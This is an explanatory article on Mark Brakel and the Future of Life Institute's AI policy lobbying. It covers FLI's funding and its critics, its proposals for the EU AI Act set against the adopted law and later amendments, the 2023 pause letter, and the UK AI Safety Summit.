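# Mark Brakel and the Future of Life Institute's work on AI policy

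## Mark Brakel's role at the Future of Life Institute

Mark Brakel is a Dutch policy specialist and former diplomat who directs policy at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US-based nonprofit that campaigns and makes grants to reduce large-scale risks from technology, chiefly artificial intelligence. He joined in 2021 to start FLI's work in Brussels, as the European Union began negotiating its AI Act. He now leads a policy staff that lobbies in Europe, in the United States and at the United Nations. FLI is best known for its March 2023 open letter, which asked AI laboratories to pause training their largest models.

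### Career and titles

Brakel worked in foreign policy before he moved to AI. As a diplomat, he was posted to the Dutch embassy in Iraq and worked on the Middle East in The Hague, according to a January 2022 Effective Altruism Forum post in which he and Uuk introduced FLI's European team. He had studied Arabic in Beirut, Damascus and Tunis, and holds a degree in philosophy, politics and economics from Oxford and a master's from the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies. A Berlin conference biography, AIDAQ's *Mark Brakel*, adds that he helped develop an entrepreneurship programme for young Iraqis while at the embassy and once ran for the Dutch parliament. Neither the post nor the biography lists any work on AI before 2021. He chose AI because he thought work in the field could be effective and too few people were doing it, according to NEWS.am's summary of a Politico profile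 of FLI.

The same summary dates his arrival at FLI to May 2021 and the opening of the Brussels office to the middle of that year. On 2 November 2023, in the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Mark Brakel on the UK AI Summit*, Brakel said he had joined two and a half years earlier, which fits the May date. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, so he started within weeks of the draft. A bibliography entry, AI Digital Ethics Utrecht's *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act*, lists him as the author of the comments FLI sent to the Commission that year.

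His first title was Director of European Policy. He held it in January 2022 and still held it when Politico interviewed him, no earlier than November 2022, since the article mentions Elon Musk's mass layoffs at Twitter. A year later the podcast's host introduced him as FLI's director of policy, so he was probably promoted during those twelve months. The date is hard to narrow further because FLI's biographical page, *Mark Brakel*, lists his posts in order but without dates. It is therefore unclear whether he was running policy for Europe or for the whole institute when FLI published the pause letter in March 2023.

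Someone else had led FLI's US policy work. An undated biography from the think tank CNAS, *Jared Brown*, lists Brown, a former analyst at the Congressional Research Service, as FLI's Director of U.S. and International Policy. FLI later advertised for a new head of US policy in a forum post, *FLI is hiring a new Director of US Policy*, which mentions "an upcoming departure from the team". The post gives no year, but its conference dates suggest the summer of 2022. It doesn't name the person leaving, who may well have been Brown.

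Brakel is FLI's Global Director of Policy, though "Global" is a recent addition to his title. SCAI's *Mark Brakel* (2025) still listed him as Director of Policy for an April 2025 AI conference in Singapore. His job may not have changed much, since WAICF's *Mark Brakel*, a speaker page for the 2024 edition of a French AI trade fair, already described him as leading FLI's advocacy in the EU, in the US and at the UN.

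### The institute and its money

Five people founded FLI in March 2014: the cosmologists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the AI researcher Viktoriya Krakovna, and Meia Chita-Tegmark, then a postdoctoral scholar. The Future of Life Institute's staff list, *Our people*, shows the same five as its board today, with Tegmark as chair and Aguirre as president and chief executive. FLI is based in Campbell, California, and has offices in Brussels, London and Washington. It is mainly concerned with existential risk, the risk of an event that would wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future, and above all with the possibility that people lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves. It also works on nuclear weapons, biotechnology and lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

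Musk paid for FLI's first research grants with a gift of $10 million in 2015. In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, changed FLI's scale by giving it cryptocurrency worth $665.8 million, as InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* reports. Most of the gift became endowment, and the rest went into a grant programme on existential risk. The $665.8 million sometimes given as the size of FLI's endowment is therefore the value of the whole gift.

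FLI has barely needed other donors since. According to the same profile, its income in 2023 was $624,714, of which one individual gave $600,000. In 2025 FLI spent $46.2 million and did little fundraising, according to its *Finances* page, so the endowment covered the difference. The spending included $26.7 million in grants to other charities, $6.5 million for outside contractors and professional fees, $5.8 million for media and outreach, and $5.0 million for staff. FLI does not report policy work separately, so these figures don't show what Brakel's team costs.

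A lobby with this kind of funding attracts the complaint that a few very rich people have paid to put extreme AI risk in front of lawmakers, who then give it more attention than it deserves and neglect harms that are already happening. Politico's late 2022 profile, as summarized by NEWS.am, reported that some people had a similar worry about FLI, fearing that its concern with unlikely threats would distract from more pressing ones. The article also pointed to Musk's patronage and to FLI's links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. Many of its members give priority to preventing human extinction. FLI advertised both its Brussels and its US vacancies on the movement's forum.

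The complaint first gained support in Washington over a different organisation, Open Philanthropy, a funder backed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Fortune (2023), following a Politico investigation, reported that Open Philanthropy supported AI fellows working inside Congress. Many of Politico's sources called this a conflict of interest, though it was permitted.

The charge has since become part of a larger fight over AI rules. In October 2025 the White House adviser David Sacks and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, separately alleged that some safety advocates were serving themselves or hidden billionaires. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reported that safety groups called this an attempt to intimidate critics. In September 2026 a Washington Examiner investigation, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier,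 2026), traced the backing of several organisations to allies of the AI company Anthropic. By then the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism by name for spreading AI "doom". *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the administration's critics called the attack a distraction from growing public concern about AI.

A New York Post story did name FLI, relying on a report by the Bull Moose Project, an advocacy group. The report described a network of donors around Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy's new name) and said they had given more than $611 million to candidates, political groups and safety organisations "such as Future of Life Institute". The Pixel Envy blog post *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes the story and calls it deceptive. The story is at least a poor account of FLI, because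 FLI's largest donor by far is Buterin, not Moskovitz.

FLI says that no donor steers it. It takes no money from governments, large technology companies or any company trying to build artificial general intelligence, and it lists Anthropic and Musk's SpaceXAI among those it refuses. FLI also says that Buterin's gift came without conditions and that he has no part in its decisions. Tallinn is the only donor with a say, as one of five board directors who are all subject to the same conflict-of-interest policy.

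The policy, if followed, addresses the suspicion that AI companies pay FLI directly, but it does less to address the older complaint about Buterin's gift. Buterin cannot threaten to withdraw money he has already given, which protects FLI from pressure by him. But an institute funded by one man's gift also has no members or other funders to answer to, so nobody outside its board can easily stop it from lobbying for something unpopular or mistaken.

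Whether FLI's influence is "outsized" depends on the comparison. The consumer group Public Citizen counted more than 3,500 federal lobbyists who worked on AI in a single year, a quarter of all those in Washington, according to Energy Daily. FLI has 20 policy staff across all countries. But it spends $46 million a year, which probably makes it very large compared with other charities that lobby on AI.

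FLI's leaders told supporters in its *2024 Annual Report* (2026) that they had helped shape the AI Act, and in the *2023 Annual Report* (2025) they credited the policy team with shaping rules in both the EU and the US. Organisations write such reports for donors and sympathisers, so these claims are weak evidence unless people FLI lobbied confirm them.

### The policy team and its work

When Brakel and Risto Uuk wrote their forum post in January 2022, they were FLI's whole EU team and were hiring a third member. Uuk, who also joined in 2021, began as a policy researcher and is now Head of European Policy and Research. Michael Kleinman, Head of U.S. Policy, came from Meta's AI policy team and had earlier directed work on technology and human rights at Amnesty International USA, according to his FLI biography, *Michael Kleinman*. Ann Deer leads engagement with the UN, and Oliver Ritchie leads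 UK policy. These titles are from FLI's current staff list, which gives no starting dates.

Other jobs on the list are divided by subject or level of government. Anna Hehir leads work on military AI, Dalia Hashad handles US state affairs, and Jason Van Beek is Chief Government Affairs Officer. Hamza Chaudhry, based in Washington, leads FLI's dealings with the federal government on AI and national security, including cyber weapons and the security of computing hardware, according to his Federation of American Scientists profile, *Hamza Chaudhry*.

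A team like this doesn't decide what a law says, but it can give usable text and arguments to the people who do, while the text can still be changed. In Brussels, this usually starts with a position paper. The Commission publishes a draft and invites comments, and the group replies with the articles it would change and its reasons. The group then proposes legal wording, because a single word can determine how widely a rule applies. For example, the Commission's draft of the AI Act banned manipulative AI only where it used "subliminal" methods, and Brakel thought this left loopholes.

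The team then has to find allies in both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, because both must agree to a law. Brakel and Uuk reported contacts with Sweden, Estonia, Belgium, the Netherlands and France, but admitted that their team was too small to cover many capitals. They paid special attention to the countries about to chair the Council, which at that point were France, followed by Czechia and Sweden. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a centre-right member of the Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Politico that FLI's people were pragmatic and had legal and technical expertise, though they were "sometimes a bit too worried about technology".

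The rest is publicity, some of it aimed at specialists. FLI built a website that explains the AI Act, and Uuk runs a newsletter on the law with more than 50,000 subscribers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Risto Uuk*. Brakel posts video updates on LinkedIn and gives interviews. AIDAQ records that he has also briefed the European Parliament, the Bundestag's defence committee and, in Geneva, the UN's group of experts on autonomous weapons. In October 2023 he attended a round table at the British embassy in Washington, where British diplomats told American agencies what they wanted from the coming AI safety summit.

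Many people contributed to FLI's work, so its output is a poor guide to what Brakel himself did. In the November 2023 podcast, he credited a colleague with FLI's recommendations for that summit. According to Uuk's biography, Uuk contributed to the AI Act's provisions on general-purpose AI. Brakel's name on the 2021 comments to the Commission is stronger evidence of authorship than his job title is for anything FLI published later.

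### The kinds of AI model at issue

Much of the team's work concerns rules for the most capable AI systems, and the debate has several overlapping names for them.

General-purpose AI is AI that can do many distinct tasks and that companies can build into many products. OpenAI's GPT-4, one of the models behind the chatbot ChatGPT, is an example because it can draft a letter, write code or answer questions about a medical leaflet. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is not general-purpose because it does only one kind of task.

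A foundation model is a model that a developer trains for general use so that others can build products on it. The term emphasizes the model's place in a supply chain. In the European debate of 2023, people often used it for the same systems as "general-purpose AI".

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models that qualify change as the technology improves. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but has long since stopped being one, although its uses are as general as they were then.

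Brakel has combined the terms, speaking in the podcast of "general purpose slash frontier models". The choice of term matters more in a statute than in conversation because it determines who has to comply. A rule for general-purpose AI can cover many developers, while a rule for frontier AI covers only the few that build the most advanced models. It also matters whether a law regulates the model itself or only its uses. Brakel gave the example of a hospital that builds a patient chatbot on GPT-4. Under a law that covers only uses, the hospital is responsible for whatever the chatbot tells a patient, though it did not train the model and may not understand how it works.

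## What FLI asked of the EU AI Act and what the law adopted

The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 regulated AI by its use. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring by governments, and set requirements for "high-risk" uses in eight listed areas, including hiring. Most other uses carried few duties or none. The duties fell on whoever put an AI system on the market for a particular purpose, so a company that sold a model with no particular purpose could largely avoid them. *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) compared fitting such models into the Act to forcing a square peg into a round hole. FLI wanted the companies that train these models to have duties of their own.

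### Who answers for the hospital's chatbot

In the Future of Life Institute podcast, Brakel said that the first draft made the hospital in his example liable for "anything and everything" its GPT-4 chatbot put out. This was too strong, because the AI Act is a product-safety law and doesn't settle who compensates a patient misled by a chatbot. The EU consulted separately on AI liability, and FLI responded to that consultation too, according to Eryk (2021), in *FLI Summer 2021 Newsletter*. In addition, the hospital would have had heavy duties only if its chatbot counted as high-risk, for example as a medical device. If the chatbot only booked appointments, the hospital would have had to tell patients that they were talking to a machine, and little else.

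Brakel's point holds for high-risk uses. A hospital whose chatbot assessed symptoms would have had to document the training data and show that the system was accurate and secure. OpenAI, which had chosen the data and trained the model, would have had no duty to help the hospital do this.

Under FLI's proposal, OpenAI would have had to meet safety requirements for the model and pass an outside assessment before selling it in the EU. It would also have had to ask what the hospital's chatbot was for and check later that its purpose had not changed. The hospital would have kept the duties that depend on its own use, such as staff oversight, logs and extra accuracy tests.

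The final Act divides responsibility in a similar way but requires less of OpenAI. OpenAI must document its model and give the hospital the information needed to build on it. If the model is among the most advanced, OpenAI must also test it for large-scale risks. The hospital is responsible for the chatbot. Under Article 25, a hospital that repurposes a general system for a high-risk use becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on all the duties of one.

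The hospital would not normally become responsible for the underlying model too if it adapted GPT-4 with its own records. The Act does not address this, but the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 do. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that, under the guidelines, a business becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. A hospital is unlikely to use that much.

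### From the 2021 comments to the 2023 position paper

In its first comments, in August 2021, FLI identified the right problem but proposed only a loose remedy. It asked for a risk assessment of all of a system's intended uses and foreseeable misuses, according to excerpts published by AI Digital Ethics Utrecht. A second Utrecht note says FLI gave the example of GPT-3, an older OpenAI model that often linked Muslims with violence, a bias that could surface in any product built on it. FLI also wanted the EU's planned AI board to be able to change the Act without restrictions, which would have given officials a power that normally belongs to legislators. Although Utrecht credits Brakel with the comments, FLI's own listing names only the institute.

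In March 2022, FLI's *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act*, which lists Brakel as the contact, proposed new articles that would make developers responsible for general-purpose systems and require an outside assessment before sale. FLI's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act*, which lists Uuk as the contact, proposed the same articles in May, six months before ChatGPT came out.

*FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) is the best evidence of what Brakel wanted from the Act, because he and Uuk signed it themselves. It addressed the trilogue, the closing negotiation between the Parliament, the Council and the Commission, and contains five main demands.

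The Parliament had written special rules for foundation models, while the Council treated all general-purpose AI alike. Brakel and Uuk preferred the Council's approach because a provider could escape the Parliament's rules by changing how it sold its model. They classed GPT-4 as a foundation model because other companies built on it, but not Claude, which they said Anthropic offered only as a stand-alone product. A provider might therefore bar European firms from building on its model to avoid the stricter rules. Brakel and Uuk also wanted a definition wide enough to cover systems that act or plan, and cited chemists who had adapted a language model to synthesise molecules.

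Banks must run "know your customer" checks, which means finding out who their customers are and watching for suspicious activity. Brakel and Uuk wanted AI providers to run similar checks on business users by recording what each one planned to do, checking regularly, and restricting or withdrawing access if the use was dangerous. They noted that Microsoft had proposed a version of this and that OpenAI favoured it. They expected little burden because the checks would probably apply to a "select number of customers", but their draft clause had no such limit, and they called downstream applications "innumerable". The checks could also show a large provider what its smaller competitors were planning. The draft tried to prevent this by barring providers from gathering information that could harm competition.

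**Third-party conformity assessment.** The Council would have let providers check their own compliance. Brakel and Uuk wanted a notified body (an outside organisation that a government has approved) to examine the provider's quality management and technical documents before sale. They also wanted accredited auditors to test models for dangerous capabilities, possible use in weapons and risks to society, and to refuse certification if the provider could not show adequate safeguards. They argued that flaws in one model can spread to products in many sectors, and that developers themselves often don't know what a model can do. But nobody had settled which tests a model should pass, and Brakel agreed in the podcast that this needed much more research.

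The Council's text exempted a provider from its duties if its instructions ruled out every high-risk use and the provider had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. Brakel and Uuk wanted to delete this clause. They argued that it would let a large company shift the whole burden to its smaller customers by adding a line to the manual.

FLI asked for a new, independent EU agency, the AI Office, so that enforcement would not vary from country to country. Developers would tell the office about planned releases, civil society would take part in its talks with companies, and vetted researchers would get access to advanced models.

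Brakel and Uuk also argued on economic grounds that compute, data and talent would determine Europe's place in AI, and that weakening the law would not make up for a lack of them. They added that strict rules could help European companies build a reputation for trustworthy products. Their example was commercial aviation, where the risk of death fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008 while passenger traffic grew by 5% a year.

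The figures show that an industry can grow under heavy regulation, but not that regulation caused either the safety or the growth. The same 83% appears in accounts of the US Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a voluntary partnership between the regulator and the industry, so cooperation may deserve at least some of the credit. Aviation regulators in 1998 could also draw on decades of crash investigations, whereas AI regulators had almost no comparable evidence.

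### The deadlock of November 2023

When Brakel recorded the podcast on 2 November 2023, he thought the Act was moving toward what FLI wanted. He said the new text placed responsibility where it belonged. Within weeks, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules on foundation models. They proposed codes of conduct instead, along with "model cards", short documents in which a developer describes a model and its limits.

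The three governments argued that the risk lies in how people use AI, so the law should regulate uses, not the technology itself. France also had Mistral to protect, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. Both were young developers that hoped to compete with the American laboratories.

FLI replied the same month in *Protect the EU AI Act*, which names no author. FLI rejected the comparison of a general-purpose model to a hammer, whose maker can't prevent its misuse. A model's developer chooses the training data and the design, and these choices affect every product built on the model. Companies such as OpenAI also charge for access to their models, so FLI thought the models should be treated as products. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents 45,000 enterprises, also objected to putting the burden on the firms that build applications.

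FLI criticized codes of conduct by pointing out that X, formerly Twitter, had simply left the EU's voluntary code on disinformation. FLI also thought model cards were no better, since developers had used them for years and wrote them about their own products. These criticisms were well founded, but its claim that "no other product can autonomously deceive users" was less careful and more a slogan than an argument.

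The dispute also complicates Brakel's earlier claim in the podcast that lobbyists for major US companies were mostly to blame for the Act's delays and exemptions. The most serious threat to the rules on foundation models came from three European governments, acting at least partly on behalf of European companies.

The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023 that kept binding duties for all general-purpose models and reserved the heaviest for the most advanced. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* describes the change as a move from "high" to "systemic" risk, meaning that the law now regulated these models based on their possible effect on society as well as their uses. The codes remained, but companies would now use them to show that they were meeting mandatory duties.

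### The final text

The table compares the July 2023 requests with the Act.

| FLI's request | Result | What the Act provides |
|---|---|---|
| One definition for all general-purpose AI | Adopted | Article 3 has a single definition, without a separate class of foundation models |
| "Know your customer" checks | Left out | Providers must inform business customers about the model but need not check what they do with it |
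| Third-party conformity assessment | Left out | Providers of the most advanced models carry out their own evaluations |
| No escape by excluding high-risk uses | Adopted in part | The duties on models apply whatever the instructions say, but a provider that rules out high-risk uses of its system need not hand over documents to a company that ignores this |
| Harm to "society as a whole" as a legal risk | Adopted in part | It counts for the most advanced models but not when regulators decide whether an application is high-risk |
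| An independent EU agency | Adopted in part | The AI Office is a unit of the Commission |
| Notice of planned releases | Adopted in part | A company must tell the Commission once it knows that a model will fall into the most advanced group |

Article 53 of the Act sets out the basic duties of providers of general-purpose models. They must keep technical documents for the authorities, give information to companies that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model is in the top tier. FLI had wanted the Act to cover open-source systems on the same terms as others.

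Article 55 adds duties for models "with systemic risk". The provider must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce any systemic risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

A model belongs to this tier under Article 51 if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that it does once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary calculations such as multiplying two numbers). Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 of these a second could reach the threshold in under 12 days. The Commission can also add a model that falls below the threshold to the tier if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

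The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explained that the 10^25 threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were then developing. Compute is a rough guide to danger, but a company can estimate it before training begins. A fixed threshold covers more models as computing gets cheaper. The Commission must adjust it when necessary, though the July 2026 text still had 10^25. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a guide figure a hundred times lower, 10^23, for deciding whether a model is general-purpose.

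FLI had not asked for a tier of this kind. Brakel and Uuk wanted the full set of duties to apply to every general-purpose system, so the law is considerably narrower than their proposal.

FLI had more success with some of its older requests. In 2022 it asked for EU whistleblower protection for AI developers, which Article 87 provides. It also warned against banning manipulative AI only where a company intended to distort behaviour, and Article 5 covers systems that distort behaviour even if the company did not intend it. But legislators rejected its proposal to make it easier to add new areas to the high-risk list.

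Brakel pointed out that the Act covers only AI on the EU market, so a Slovak company could export a surveillance system to Uganda without complying with it. None of the requests above would have closed this gap. He did not object to the exemption for military AI, because he thought European members of NATO were too divided to agree on rules.

### The Code of Practice and the delay

The Act's duties for advanced models are broad, and a Code of Practice explains how a company can meet them. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

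Companies lobbied over the Code throughout its drafting. Meta refused to sign, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That July, more than 40 European executives, including the heads of Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main obligations. Most of the relevant providers still signed the Code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

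The Code includes a little of the auditing that FLI had failed to get into the Act. It calls for independent evaluators to assess signatories' most advanced models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. Unlike the auditors in FLI's proposal, these evaluators can't block a release. Formal certification would also need agreed standards, and the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

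The duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Under Article 101, it can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

In the spring of 2026, before those powers began, Anthropic held back its Mythos model, fearing that people could use it to exploit software flaws, and briefed the Commission on the risks. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* reported that Anthropic, as a signatory of the Code, was already in regular contact with the AI Office. The newsletter also summarized an argument by Jimmy Farrell of the policy group Pour Demain that the Act gave the AI Office a legal basis for some oversight if Anthropic planned to deploy Mythos in the EU.

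Civil society had a weaker position than FLI had hoped. According to the same newsletter, 35 organisations and researchers complained that the Act's Advisory Forum, the only formal channel for civil society groups, still did not exist seven months after applications closed.

Meanwhile, the Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), proposed on 19 November 2025, would postpone another part of the law, the rules for high-risk systems, mainly because the European standards bodies had twice missed their deadlines. Talks broke down in spring 2026 over whether machinery and medical devices should follow their own sector laws instead of the AI Act. The centre-right in the Parliament wanted this, with German support, but several member states and the centre-left opposed it.

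After the breakdown, negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 7 May, and the Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council of the European Union adopted the law on 29 June, according to its *Voting result* (2026), and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reported that it appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July.

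The rules for the listed high-risk uses will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2028. The new law also bans AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. It amends the EU's machinery regulation, a change the Commission had not proposed, so the negotiators probably made some concessions on machinery. They do not seem to have exempted medical technology in general, since the European Commission's *AI Act* overview still lists AI for robot-assisted surgery as high-risk.

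The delay gives a hospital whose chatbot counts as a medical device twelve more months before the main obligations apply, which were due in August 2027. For the listed uses, the delay is sixteen months. The timetable for general-purpose models did not change, so OpenAI gets no extra time, and FLI kept the part of the Act it had campaigned for hardest. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly postponed the obligations.

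There is little public evidence of Brakel's part in the disputes over the Code and the delay. FLI followed the talks closely in its newsletter, but in the newsletter issue on their breakdown it summarized other people's reporting and took no position.

### How much was FLI's doing

In the podcast, Brakel said FLI had asked "from the very beginning" for rules on general systems like GPT-4, and the papers largely support this. The 2021 comments raised the problem, and the March 2022 text put the duties on developers well before ChatGPT made the subject popular.

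FLI's 2022 paper credited Axel Voss, a German centre-right member of the Parliament, with proposing a version of the same rule, and cited similar arguments by the Dutch organisation ALLAI. Voss employed Kai Zenner, the adviser who praised FLI's expertise to Politico, so people in his office clearly listened to FLI. Whether Voss took the idea from FLI is unknown.

The Council added language on general-purpose AI in 2022, as Tech Policy Press's *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk* noted. In 2023 a separate group of experts, including Timnit Gebru and researchers at the AI Now Institute, pressed for rules throughout a model's development. More than 50 people and organisations signed their brief, AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk should not be excluded from EU AI Act*. By then ChatGPT had made it hard for any legislator to ignore these models. The Parliament wrote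 its duties for foundation models before Brakel and Uuk published their July paper, so the paper can't have been the source of those duties.

FLI was most successful where the Parliament, the Council or other groups already agreed with it. Its two demands that went furthest beyond the legislators' own texts, outside certification and customer checks, both failed. FLI may still have had influence in 2021 and 2022, when fewer people were working on the issue and a ready-made article could save an overworked parliamentary office weeks of drafting. To confirm this, someone who wrote the early amendments would have to say where the wording came from.

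## The pause letter, the UK AI Safety Summit and the US Congress

While the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, FLI appealed directly to the AI companies. FLI published the pause letter on 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4.

### The letter and its aftermath

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to include every major developer and to be verifiable by outsiders. If the companies could not arrange this quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules, and independent auditors would check that developers followed them. Other AI research could continue.

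The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, audits and certification, and liability for harm caused by AI. The AI Act alone took more than three years, so no legislature was likely to deliver all that in six months, and the pause would at best have given governments a head start.

The best-known signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May and more than 30,000 by September. Some of the early signatures were fake. Future of Life Institute (2023) explained that someone had shared the letter on social media before its release, and that people had then maliciously added other people's names.

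Brakel also signed the letter. The 5 May copy lists him as Director of Policy, so he had probably moved up from the European post within weeks of the letter's release. There is no sign that he wrote it. Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, credited FLI's president, Max Tegmark, with helping to lead the effort.

No laboratory paused. Within six months, Meta had released Llama 2, Anthropic had released Claude 2, and Musk had announced his own AI company, xAI. FLI admitted in its newsletter *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later* that the race between companies had only intensified.

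Governments responded to the pause letter more than the companies did. Hurst (2023) reported in *Six months ago experts called for a pause to AI experiments* that the letter had been cited at a US Senate hearing and that the European Parliament had formally replied to it. Brakel told Hurst that FLI had not expected such a response, and joked that the institute had become "the letter organisation".

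FLI implied that the pause letter had a larger effect. Its *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) listed a stronger draft of the AI Act, hearings in Congress and emergency meetings at the White House among the events since the letter. But these also followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which would have worried politicians even without the letter. Brakel himself pointed to Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as another cause. He thought policymakers had become more serious about the subject after Hinton left Google that May and began to warn about AI.

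Ian Hogarth, an investor who signed the pause letter, later chaired the British government's taskforce on foundation models.

In November 2023 Brakel attended a government summit on AI safety, and more were already planned. On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, he said that if you had predicted this in February, the month before the letter, he "would have laughed you out of the room". He argued that campaigners should ask for more than the commitments companies were then offering. Politics had changed so much in nine months that he saw little reason to settle early for what seemed feasible.

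FLI's demands grew in October 2025, when it published a call for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until it is reliably safe and has public support (The Jakarta Post, 2025).

The idea of slowing down has also gained support inside AI companies. In June 2026 Anthropic raised the possibility of a pause because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. Fortune (2026) reported that the company planned to discuss this with policymakers, researchers and civil society. The next month, more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development. According to Fortune (2026), they included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They wanted the means to slow down if it became necessary, whereas FLI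 had called for an immediate stop in 2023.

Brakel has kept to the more urgent position. In September 2026, when several heads of state called for control of frontier models, he responded that AI companies must come under pressure to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Media room*. Unlike the 2023 demand, this one targets a way of doing research, regardless of model size.

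### The objection about present harms

Some of the letter's sharpest critics were researchers whose work it cited. Its first reference is "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that FLI had taken questionable ideas for granted and set priorities that suited its own supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said. She also thought it unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". FLI suggested using the amount of compute in a training run as a guide, as the AI Act later did.

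The four researchers then published a joint response accusing FLI of "fearmongering and AI hype". According to BusinessWorld, they argued that visions of an AI utopia or apocalypse were a distraction and that responsibility lay with the people who build the systems. Tegmark dismissed a separate suspicion that the letter was meant to slow Musk's competitors, and said Musk had no part in drafting it.

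The criticism was partly fair. The letter mentioned propaganda and job losses, but as things that society might "let" happen. It didn't discuss discrimination by systems already in use, although the paper by Mitchell and her colleagues did. The two sides disagreed less about the law, since both FLI and Gebru wanted the AI Act to put duties on developers.

Brakel replied in the podcast, without mentioning Mitchell or her co-authors. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI three days earlier. It required companies to give the government the results of red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and also dealt with AI in housing, employment and education. Brakel said this "puts to bed this endless ethics versus safety debate", since one instrument could address the whole range of harms. He gave the AI Act as a second example because it covers both hiring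 software and frontier models.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks lawmakers must choose between the two kinds of risk. It doesn't fully answer Mitchell, whose complaint was about who sets the priorities. A law can cover both kinds of risk on paper while officials spend most of their time on the one a well-funded lobby cares about. President Trump also revoked Biden's order, one of Brakel's two examples, in January 2025.

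Brakel's choice of topics is better evidence that he took present harms seriously. He described at length the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities looked for fraud using an algorithm that took second nationality into account. Innocent families had to repay years of benefits at once. Some lost their children to the care system, and some people killed themselves. FLI had suggested that the British summit discuss this scandal and Australia's similar "Robodebt" affair before turning to catastrophic risks. More recently, FLI has worked on harms from AI companion apps. In March 2026 it announced a partnership with Florida's state agencies to train crisis counsellors and collect reports of harm.

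### Bletchley Park

The United Kingdom held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. FLI sent its advice in September, in *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* (2023). Brakel's name is on the cover, but Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre signed the letter inside, and Brakel credited a colleague with the recommendations.

FLI drafted a declaration for the governments to sign. It would have committed them to meet every six months, spend more on safety research, and start designing a global agency for advanced AI. They would also have had to draw up national strategies that included compulsory outside audits of dangerous models before release, monitoring of large computing facilities, and limits on open-source release of the most capable systems.

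FLI had suggested holding the first follow-up meeting in May 2024, and South Korea co-hosted a summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May. Brakel said he was "super happy" that the British had agreed to the six-month interval. But the UK government's objectives for Bletchley, which FLI's paper refers to, already included "a forward process for international collaboration". Britain was therefore planning some kind of follow-up before FLI made its case, so FLI can have influenced only the timing.

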